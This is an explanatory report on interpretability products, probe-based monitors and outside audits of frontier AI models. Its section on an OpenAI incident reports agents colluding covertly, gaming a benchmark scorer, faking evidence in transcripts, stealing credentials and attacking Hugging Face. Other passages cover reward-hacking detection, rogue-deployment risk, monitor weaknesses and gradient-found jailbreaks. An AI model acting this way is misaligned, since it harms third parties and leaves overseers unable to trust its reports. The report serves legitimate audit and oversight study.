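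Customers who didn't know which features they wanted could find them in three ways, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm. Auto Steer took a short request and chose the features and their strengths. Feature search let users browse the features and find others similar to one they had picked. Contrastive search compared two sets of example conversations and ranked the features that best distinguished them.

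With contrastive search, the association could have supplied 50 courteous replies to repair requests and 50 curt ones. The top features might have tracked courtesy, or they might have tracked length if the curt replies were also shorter. Staff would have needed pairs of similar length to tell the difference. Ember made the search easy but left customers to choose the examples, which the philosophy students in the PatchLens workshop found hard.

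Price would not have been an obstacle. Contrary Research lists a price of $1.90 per million tokens for the larger model and a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute, so processing 2,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would have cost $3.80 and taken 40 minutes.

Goodfire's own demonstrations were modest. One classifier used three features ("partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion") to judge whether financial text was positive or negative. It was right 75% of the time, but the announcement doesn't compare this with the accuracy of guessing "positive" every time, which would have been nearly as high if 70% of the texts were positive.

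Ember was openly available for only a short time. In April 2025 Goodfire raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic and said it would develop Ember "in partnership with customers", according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). That month Goodfire also added a note to the launch announcement, describing Ember as a general-purpose platform and the Llama service as an early application of it. On a later page about its work for the Japanese company Rakuten, Goodfire asks anyone interested in Ember to get in touch.

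In February 2026 Goodfire announced that it had deprecated its "SAE demo interface and API", meaning it no longer supported them. The notice doesn't name Ember, but Ember was the company's API for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, an independent profile from October 2026, still lists the Ember API but describes the company as moving this work into a newer platform, Silico.

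A check that an association had built on Ember would therefore have lasted about 14 months. A programmer could have rebuilt some of the service, because Goodfire had published the dictionaries behind it. A buyer of any hosted tool should ask what it could keep if the vendor closed the service.

### Features that Ember left out

Before the launch, Goodfire removed features that it associated with dangerous content, explicit material or malicious behaviour. It also filtered users' messages and the models' replies. Safety researchers could ask by e-mail to study the removed features, and Goodfire decided whether to agree.

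Removing harmful features was a reasonable precaution for a public service, since someone who strengthens one may get harmful text out of the model. Goodfire had worked with Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems, on using features to provoke such behaviour deliberately. But auditors are often looking for the features that a cautious vendor would remove.

If the association's staff had searched Ember for hostility towards immigrants and found nothing, the usual explanations would be a poor label or a gap in the dictionary, but Goodfire might also have removed the feature. Searching with a hostile message can't find a removed feature, and Goodfire's filter might block the message anyway.

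Anyone who audits a model through a hosted tool should ask the vendor how many features the dictionary contains, how many of them customers can see, and who decided which to hide. If the vendor won't answer, a search that finds nothing provides almost no evidence that the model is harmless.

### Silico

Ember gave customers functions to call, and Silico adds an AI agent that uses such functions for them. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, the user sets a research goal, and Silico plans experiments, runs them across several computers and returns results that the user can inspect. Its tools include probes, sparse autoencoders, tests of cause and effect, and data attribution, which looks for the training examples that led to a model's behaviour.

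Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* promises to show customers when a prediction rests on an accidental pattern in the training data. The company also offers a "health check" for faults such as undertraining. These are the company's own claims, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of them.

Verdantix lists a version of Goodfire's platform that individual researchers can download to a Mac and an enterprise version that runs on a customer's own infrastructure. Enterprise customers pay $1,000 per user per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. They can instead hire Goodfire's engineers for a research project, which can easily cost $1 million or more. A $1 million project costs about as much as a year's access for 83 users.

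Goodfire sells Silico to companies that train or fine-tune models. The association does neither, but its supplier may. The supplier's engineers could use Silico to compare the fine-tuned chatbot with the original Gemma and give the association the results.

The agent reduces the programming involved, but someone still has to ask a question that an experiment can answer and notice when the result has another explanation. The AI investigators described earlier had some similar tools and often did no better with them than without them.

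### Rakuten's filter for personal data

The most detailed customer report is Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, which staff of the two companies wrote in 2025. Rakuten wanted to find and remove names, addresses, phone numbers and e-mail addresses in English and Japanese messages to its AI agents before any further processing. For privacy reasons, the team could not train on real messages, so it used invented ones and hoped the result would also work on real messages.

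The system doesn't inspect the model that answers Rakuten's customers. A second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message alongside the main one, and the filter uses that model's activations. Written as formulas, the steps for each token are

$$z = \text{BatchTopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h), \qquad p = \text{clf}(z)$$

Here $h$ is the activation after layer 12, and $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,768 features. BatchTopK keeps the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, which gives the list $z$. The classifier, clf, then labels the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an e-mail address or none of these. An SAE probe like this one uses features as its input, where an ordinary probe would use $h$ directly.

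Avoiding missed items was the priority, so the team's main measure was recall, $R$, the share of personal data that the system flags. To compare the probe with simply asking a language model to find the data, the team used an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, $P$, the share of flagged items that really are personal data:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Llama 3.1 8B scored 51% when the team prompted it to find the personal data, while the probe on the same model's activations scored 96%. This shows that a model's activations can contain information missing from its answers. The result is less useful for comparing products, because a buyer would be unlikely to use such a small model for this job without training it first.

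The comparisons with large commercial models and with DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that the team had trained specifically for this task, matter more. The commercial models performed about as well as the probe at finding the data, but they cost 10 times as much (GPT-5 Mini) or 500 times as much (Claude Opus 4.1). Goodfire's promotional page about the project gives the range as 15 to 500 times. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when finding half of an item was enough.

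Goodfire acknowledges this, and writes that in some settings a customer shouldn't use probes at all. It argues that probes are more flexible than a specially trained model. Once the second model is running, adding a probe for another kind of data takes almost no extra computing and leaves the existing probes unchanged, whereas a specially trained model needs more training, which can make it worse at its old task.

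The SAE probes also did better than ordinary probes, especially on real messages, which surprised the team. Most earlier tests, including the one by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had suggested the opposite. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons, including its smaller dictionary, the larger gap between invented and real messages, and the Japanese text. The SAE probes had no advantage on English text alone in Goodfire's own tests, so an English housing association that wanted a similar filter should start with an ordinary probe or a small specially trained model.

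Goodfire and Rakuten measured all of this themselves. Goodfire had no access to the real messages, so Rakuten's staff presumably ran that part of the test. Rakuten then put the filter into use, which is better evidence than a testimonial, but the report doesn't say how much personal data has got through since. A high F1 score can also hide misses, since a filter with 99% precision and 93% recall has an F1 of 96% but lets through seven in every 100 items of personal data.

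### Other customer reports

The remaining reports are mostly short and come from Goodfire or its investors. Prima Mente, a medical company, had built a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire's researchers examined the model and concluded that it relied mainly on the length of the fragments, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). The scientific literature had no data on whether fragment length helps with diagnosis. The pattern could be a medical discovery or an artefact of how laboratories prepared the samples, and only further medical research can determine which.

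Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, for the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation. Contrary Research reports that most of the features chosen for a visual display matched known biological structures well. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the institute, praises the tools in Goodfire's funding announcement but gives no figures.

Goodfire also claims to have halved a model's hallucinations in one project. On its home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, the company reports that a model that designs materials produced about 30% more usable candidates. It doesn't name the customer or give the starting figure for either claim, so readers can't tell, for example, whether hallucinations fell from 20% of replies to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

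These reports are good evidence that specialists can get useful results from a model's internals outside the laboratory, but they don't show what an average customer gets, because companies have little reason to publish projects that failed. If Goodfire had tried this with 20 customers and succeeded with five, the public record could look the same as if it had tried only with those five.

They also don't show that customers can do the work alone. In the cases above, Goodfire's staff did at least part of it, and the customers had their own technical teams. More than 200 people used Goodfire's API themselves at an event in November 2024, before Ember's launch, but Contrary Research describes them as researchers. There is no published case of an organisation like the housing association buying one of these platforms and finding a fault in its chatbot.

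### Probes as monitors

Rakuten's filter is a monitor because it checks every message as it arrives. Monitoring is probably the most common commercial use of a model's internals. Booth's *TIME* article, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that Anthropic uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google uses probes in Gemini to detect misuse. In September 2026, Goodfire's researchers presented probes for reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026).

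A simple probe measures an activation $a$ along a learned direction $w$, adds a bias $b$ and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

The earlier activation of (2, −1, 3) and direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8) give a measurement of 3.6. With a bias of −3, the total is 0.6 and $p$ is about 0.65. The monitor raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. Whoever sets the threshold has to trade off missed cases against false alarms.

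Vendors like to quote detection rates, but these say little about how many alarms are real. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad conversations, wrongly flags 2% of the others, and one conversation in 1,000 is bad. In 100,000 conversations, 100 are bad and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 99,900, or 1,998. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, which is about 1 in 22. In general,

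$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,r}{d\,r + f\,(1 - r)}$$

where $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $r$ is the share of conversations that are bad. For half the alarms to be real, this monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%.

Google's researchers got the best accuracy at low cost by combining probes with a language model instructed to classify the messages. If such a model kept 90% of the real alarms above and 5% of the false ones, about 86 real and 100 false alarms would remain, so nearly half would be real. The language model would have to process only 2,093 conversations instead of 100,000. This assumes that the probe and the language model make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if the same phrases cause errors in both.

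A small organisation may be able to tolerate the false alarms. An association with 2,000 conversations a month would get about 42, which someone could read in an afternoon. Missed cases are harder to deal with, because nobody sees them. Staff could write 20 bad conversations and see how many the monitor catches. Even if it caught all 20, its true detection rate could be well below 100%, because a monitor with a rate of 86% would catch all 20 about one time in 20.

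A monitor of this kind would suit the association if it wanted to keep tenants' personal data out of its logs. It is poorly suited to the board's question about nationality, because it checks one conversation at a time and detecting unfair treatment requires comparing conversations. The association would still need paired messages to answer that question.

### Products that read only text

Most products sold for monitoring or auditing AI record a system's inputs and outputs, including any actions it takes, and search that record for problems. Vendors often call this observability, which could easily suggest a view of the model's internals, but these products do not read the model's activations.

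Apollo Research's Watcher checks an AI coding agent's actions before the agent takes them, according to Inc. Russia. A fast filter looks for risks such as leaking data or deleting files without permission. It passes anything suspicious to a more specialised check, which can block the action or ask a person to approve it. Apollo was an early user of Ember, so its staff know that alternative well.

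The clear advantage of reading activations is that a deceptive model probably has less control over its internal states than over its words. This matters for an agent with access to a company's servers, but much less for a repairs chatbot, where the harm to a tenant is in the reply and a product that reads replies can look for it directly. Such products also work with closed models, which most buyers use.

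| What the product reads | What it can detect | What the vendor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and replies | Curt, wrong or risky replies | Logs, or a connection to the chatbot |
| An agent's actions | Deleted files, leaked data | A place between the agent and its tools |
| Activations of a second model | Properties of the text, such as personal data | The text, and its own copy of an open-weight model |
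| Activations of the chatbot's own model | What the model represents while it writes a reply | The chatbot's weights, or cooperation from whoever runs it |

Sales pages may not make clear which of these a product does, but a buyer can find out by asking a few questions. The most useful question is what the vendor would have to install. Goodfire's engineers, for example, had to capture activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open-weight model, inside the software running it. A vendor that asks only for the password to the association's ChatGPT account can't be reading ChatGPT's activations.

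The buyer should also ask which model the activations come from. A system like Rakuten's reads the internals of a second model, which don't show why the chatbot wrote what it did. The buyer should also check what a display of the chatbot's "reasoning" contains. Many models write out their working before they answer, but that working is also text generated by the model and may leave out whatever decided the answer.

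If the vendor's replies are vague, staff can ask for a demonstration on a real exchange with the chatbot and on a copy in which they have rewritten the chatbot's reply. If the product analyses both without running the chatbot's model, it is not inspecting that model's internals. It may still be worth buying, but the association could compare its price with the cost of having an ordinary language model read the same logs.

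## What outside auditors have been allowed to examine

Customers of a closed model can't read its activations, and neither can a vendor that sees only its replies. The developer can, and it can let an outside auditor examine the model and publish conclusions for customers to use. The usefulness of those conclusions depends heavily on what the developer let the auditor see. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues reported that, as far as was publicly known, every outside audit of a leading model had relied on black-box access. They argued that this was too little for a rigorous audit.

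### The case for deeper access

Testing a model by sending it messages can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Suppose a chatbot mishandles one conversation in 1,000. An auditor who tried 500 random conversations would have a 61% chance of seeing no fault (0.999^500), and would need about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. Auditors don't choose messages at random, but they are still guessing where the faults are. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the cause.

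An auditor who has a model's weights can use gradients to search for failures much more efficiently. A gradient lists how much the output would change if each number in the input changed slightly. For a picture with a million pixel values, the auditor can calculate the gradient in one pass backwards through the network, while someone without the weights would have to alter one value at a time and run the model about a million times to estimate it.

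Text is harder because a word can't change slightly, but testers can still use gradients to choose which words to try. The results often look like gibberish that no human tester would think of. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers created some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using this method on open models, whose weights they had, and then found that the same text worked on the closed ones.

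White-box access also lets auditors train the model further. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but several research teams undid almost all of this training with a small number of harmful examples. By doing the same, an auditor can learn whether the developer removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Auditors can also test the parts of a product separately. If a supplier's filter blocks rude replies, an auditor who can test only the whole product can't tell whether the model itself is polite.

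Casper and colleagues' argument for interpretability tools is weaker. They imagine an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. They argue that if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than a set of sample replies. But a capable model will almost certainly represent a user's stated politics, and, as with nationality, a classifier's failure to find the information wouldn't prove that it is missing.

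The later experiments with planted and natural behaviours weaken this part of the case further, because tools for reading a model's internals often added nothing to ordinary questioning. The arguments for letting auditors use gradients, train the model further, and see documents and data don't depend on those tools. In Anthropic's auditing game, the three teams that found the hidden objective had the training data as well as the weights. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found child-abuse material in widely used training datasets. An auditor who knows that an unrepresentative group of people rated a model's training answers knows which biases to look for.

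While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, since a language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, but this doesn't justify withholding the weights or the training data. A weak audit can do harm by making customers and regulators trust a system that nobody has examined properly.

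### Security and trade secrets

Developers mainly object that deeper access could lead to the model being leaked. Someone who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards, and a competitor could learn how the developer built it. Developers also have less respectable reasons to refuse, since an audit may expose poor performance or create legal liability.

One safeguard is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let auditors send experiments there. Some results can still reveal weights indirectly. If an auditor learned that an activation of 2 entered a connection and a value of 6 came out, dividing 6 by 2 would give a weight of 3. With enough such pairs, the auditor could rebuild part of the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests. They also describe a scheme in which auditors develop tests on a mock model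 and the developer runs the finished tests on the real one.

A developer could also share only part of the model's internal state. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, note that some interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, need information from only one layer. The developer could give the auditor that layer's activations without sharing the weights. Unless the developer had already trained a sparse autoencoder, though, the auditor would need a very large number of activations to train a useful one.

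Auditors could instead work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. In financial auditing, confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest already protect clients. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own staff may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire those staff.

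The auditor needs protection too, because a developer that sees the tests can prepare for them. Secure enclaves are areas of a computer chip that hide the data inside them from the machine's operator. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested this kind of arrangement with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the trials have covered only small systems not in commercial use.

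### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models and the companies that develop them. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Cost |
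|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | Replies and reasoning text from several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Also logits, samples of logs, safety documents and records of decisions; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
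| AAL-3 | Several years | Also the weights and activations of all models, with continuous monitoring and freedom to examine any concern | Most concealment; undisclosed large training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | New methods of evasion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |

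The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Access to activations is not required until AAL-3. Even if every leading developer met the AAL-2 goal, customers might still have no outside audit that looked inside the models. The paper suggests that AAL-3 could become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment, and it calls both dates uncertain.

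The levels also address the risk that an auditor can assess one system correctly but still misjudge the company, which deeper access to one model doesn't solve. The audited product may be the safest of several, or the company may change a filter, an instruction or a source of retrieved documents the following week. Similarly, an audit of Gemma 3 27B would not cover the association's adapted chatbot.

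According to the paper, most outside evaluators in December 2025 had the same access as ordinary users. A few collaborations with government institutes had included access to reasoning text or internal documents, but access to models' internals remained "highly limited". METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, and the paper counts that review among the first AAL-1 audits. The paper acknowledges that AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit in some other industries.

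Some of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which audit AI models and would gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to treat its recommendation to expand auditing with some caution, though the paper also gives current practice a low rating, which does not flatter those organisations.

### Reasoning text and internal documents

METR's recent work provides the clearest evidence of what developers let outsiders examine. In 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how the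 companies monitored them.

METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. METR is judging its own work, but it did have unusual access.

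The terms of the pilot limit how much readers can infer from it. A company could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its unpublished information, and METR would not disclose that it had taken part, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. Companies could also remove unpublished details, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and acknowledges that its need to stay on good terms with the companies affected its judgement. The companies could not veto the report itself, which METR describes as an improvement on earlier arrangements.

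On 20 October and 5 November 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. On 22 October it described a three-week test in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR says in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free access and computing credits from developers.

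It is not clear that any published outside audit of a closed frontier model has relied on the model's activations. METR's summary of the four-company pilot lists reasoning text and internal information among the material METR received, but not weights or activations. Developers usually arrange such work under confidential contracts, so an auditor may have examined activations without the public knowing. A buyer should still assume that an audit examined outputs and documents unless the auditor describes tests on the model's internals.

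### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a string of characters called a flag. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness could not be exploited. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they discovered they could leave messages for one another in the system they downloaded software from. Some then attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

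METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research to examine the evidence at its offices. They planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in all.

They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate their flags, but they wrongly believed that the benchmark's scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Many therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked or to fake a legitimate solution. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer.

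The evidence behind these findings was mostly text. METR received the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could easily have missed agents that used the board but took no part in the attack. It later added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, found by searching for the board's address. To check for gaps, the investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

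The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, faking results in at least 96 transcripts. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes that METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

There was also far too much text for three people to read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the agents in the attack had used the same model. One analysis didn't make clear that an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code with an innocent description. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have detected a lie.

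The conclusions about motive depend on the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete or misleading. That reasoning has some credibility because the agents wrote openly about cheating and showed little interest in disguising it. An investigator with the weights could have run the saved transcripts through the model again and recorded its activations, which might have provided a second source of evidence. METR had transcripts from the main model involved but could not run the model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Current tools for interpreting activations helped little in other experiments, so they might not have changed the findings, but nobody outside OpenAI could try them on this model.

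METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation. They did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether its planned remedies would work. A customer deciding whether to rely on OpenAI would want to know all three. OpenAI could remove any unpublished information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version, and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from removals noted in the text.

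One reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive". The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. That criticism seems fair on scope and redactions, but it is less fair on access to data, because OpenAI supplied much more data when METR asked for it.

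### Access that depends on an invitation

Developers agreed to all the access that METR describes. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that participation was voluntary at the end of 2025, and that evaluators depended on companies' goodwill. An auditor who publishes harsh findings might not be given access again, even if payment never depends on the result. The paper proposes limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

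Some laws require frontier developers to manage specific risks, but that duty doesn't by itself give an outside auditor the right to inspect a model. The paper compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act. It rates the two state laws as fully covering information security, partly covering misuse and unintended behaviour, and omitting social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It rates the European code as fully covering the first three and partly covering social harms.

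Governments have required more under other laws. The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors of very large online platforms access to source code and all relevant data, according to Tlaie and Farrell. New York City requires bias audits of automated tools used in hiring decisions, as Casper and colleagues note. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This was a proposal and did not give METR access to the companies.

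### What a housing association can use

The association can't realistically commission an audit of a frontier developer. Even the cheapest level would cost at least $300,000, or $5,000 for each of the association's 60 employees, and the developer could still refuse to cooperate. Computing would be an additional cost, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credits in its six days at OpenAI.

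Staff can read the published summaries and should look closely at the wording. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives an example of an AAL-1 conclusion, in which an auditor with three weeks of API access "found no evidence" that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This doesn't rule out that the system could assist sometimes, or with known attacks, or that a longer search would have found something. It also doesn't cover the next version of the model.

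A useful summary should answer the following questions:

- Which version of the model did the auditor test, and with which instructions and filters?
- Did the auditor see replies, reasoning text, documents, weights or activations?
- Who chose the transcripts or records, and how did the auditor check that nothing important was missing?
- What could the developer remove before publication, and could it have stopped the audit without anyone knowing?
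- Who paid, including for computing?
- What change to the system would make the conclusion out of date?

Even an excellent audit summary will probably not show the board whether its chatbot treats Polish tenants worse than others. These audits focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, stolen models and agents that escape control. A difference in how promptly a chatbot passes on complaints is too small for them to cover, and it may come from the supplier's training or instructions.

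The association could ask its supplier to pay for a much narrower audit of the chatbot itself. Such audits have no standard price. The auditor could examine the supplier's copy of the weights, the standing instructions, the retrieved documents and a sample of logs. The supplier controls most of this material, so the audit would not need Google's permission.

The audit would need a precise claim to test. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, say that such a claim should identify the system, the conditions and the result that counts as acceptable. They drew up 43 requirements for auditing how well AI systems cope with changing conditions, and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, but nobody has yet tested whether following the requirements improves a real audit. Practitioners asked for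 another requirement to cover parts of a system that somebody else controls. For the association, those parts would include the underlying model and any outside service the chatbot uses.

A suitable claim might be that the chatbot offers appointments at rates no more than five percentage points apart when two repair requests differ only in whether the tenant is Polish or British. An auditor could test this with about 1,600 replies to each version of the request, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model or its instructions. If the gap were larger, the auditor could look for a cause by using the weights to compare the supplier's model with Google's original.

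## What keeps organisations from using the tools

Researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who audit AI systems, or who use software to explain them, about what gets in their way. Most of the answers concern AI audits in general, and very little of the evidence is about tools for inspecting a model's internals.

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 audit practitioners at 24 organisations, mostly in North America. They also catalogued 390 audit tools between August 2022 and September 2023, before most of the current tools for reading language models' internals existed. The catalogue included 33 tools for explaining models and only two for communicating an audit's results.

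For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2025), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its sample leans towards Europe. The participants worked with credit scores, fraud checks and document assistants, and the explanations they discussed did not come from the models' activations.

The 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues had 43 respondents, including nine who used only models simple enough to read directly. Twenty-nine of the respondents were academics and nine worked in industry. Four had used mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal computations, and ten had used concept-based methods, a category that includes sparse autoencoders.

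*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) names two barriers to adopting tools that inspect model internals. Users need a deep understanding of models and specialised software, and most methods assume open weights. This is the informed opinion of people who work in the field, and it is not based on a survey of organisations that tried the tools and gave up. The housing association would probably face both barriers and several others, starting with access.

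### The supplier's model is closed

If the supplier keeps its fine-tuned version private, the association's staff can inspect only Google's original. Lack of access was also one of the most frequent complaints in the interviews by Ojewale and colleagues. One auditor said that companies usually let in only people willing to say nice things about the technology. Even companies that shared data often didn't say how they had sampled it or which model version it came from.

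The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives several reasons why firms hold information back from assessors. They want to protect commercial secrets, they put delivery first, or they don't realise that their systems pose risks. Some don't know what an assessor needs and worry about sharing too much. The government proposes to map what assessors need for each kind of service and turn the results into guidelines.

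The association could write its needs into the contract before signing it. Useful terms would oblige the supplier to:

- name the model and its exact version, and give notice before changing either
- run an agreed set of matched enquiries after each change and hand over the individual replies as well as the totals
- explain how it chose the test messages and whether it discarded any
- let an independent assessor examine the weights, standing instructions and retrieved documents on the supplier's own servers
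- fix and retest a confirmed fault by a set date.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Practitioners surveyed by Owotogbe and colleagues wanted audits to cover components that somebody else controls, which supports the need for such terms but doesn't show that they reveal faults. An association with 60 staff also has little bargaining power, though it would have more if several associations with the same supplier asked for the same terms.

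Some auditors don't want inside access. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that it can be a trap, because the company controls what the visitor sees, and that analysing outputs from outside is often more revealing. This is a good argument for the board's question about nationality, because staff can collect the chatbot's replies without anyone's permission.

### No dictionary fits the version in use

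If the supplier agrees to share its weights, the published dictionaries for Gemma 3 27B will run on the fine-tuned version, but they may describe it badly. The supplier can measure how badly with Goodfire's fidelity calculation, where lower is better. If the fine-tuned model's losses were 1.8 normally, 2.6 with the reconstruction and 5.0 with zeros, it would score 0.8 / 3.2 = 0.25, compared with 0.1 for the original model in the earlier example.

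A rise like that would be a reason to distrust the dictionary, but an unchanged figure would be only mildly reassuring, because it is an average over all the test text. The supplier's training might have added a narrow habit, such as a brisk tone with tenants who mention visas, without affecting the average.

Training a new dictionary is a much bigger job. One activation from this model takes about 11 kilobytes (5,376 numbers at 2 bytes each), so storing a single layer's activations for a billion tokens would take about 11 terabytes. Software can avoid this storage by calculating activations as needed, but it then has to run the model throughout training.

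An activation oracle trained on the published model may avoid the problem more cheaply, though an oracle didn't help to predict the natural behaviour of Gemma 3 27B. Comparing the activations of the supplier's model with those of the original also requires no dictionary.

### Hardware and the cost of a test

A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 54 GB of memory. A dictionary of 262,144 features has an encoder and a decoder, each with 5,376 numbers per feature:

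$$262{,}144 \times 5{,}376 \times 2 \approx 2.8 \text{ billion numbers}$$

At 2 bytes per value, the dictionary adds 5.6 GB, for a total of about 60 GB. At 4 bytes, it adds 11.3 GB, for a total of about 65 GB. Either would fit on one 80 GB GPU, with 15 to 20 GB left for the text the model is processing. Loading all four recommended dictionaries at once would leave almost no room, even at 2 bytes, so staff would load them one at a time.

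An ordinary office computer can't run this. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would reduce the model to 13.5 GB, small enough to fit on a good gaming graphics card along with a dictionary. But compression changes the activations slightly, so the dictionary may fit them less well.

Organisations without a suitable GPU can rent one. In an example by Lin, interp-engine's companion tool fits a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single GPU. Rental prices change often and differ between providers, but 20 hours would cost $60 at an assumed $3 an hour, or $200 at $10 an hour, and a housing association could afford either.

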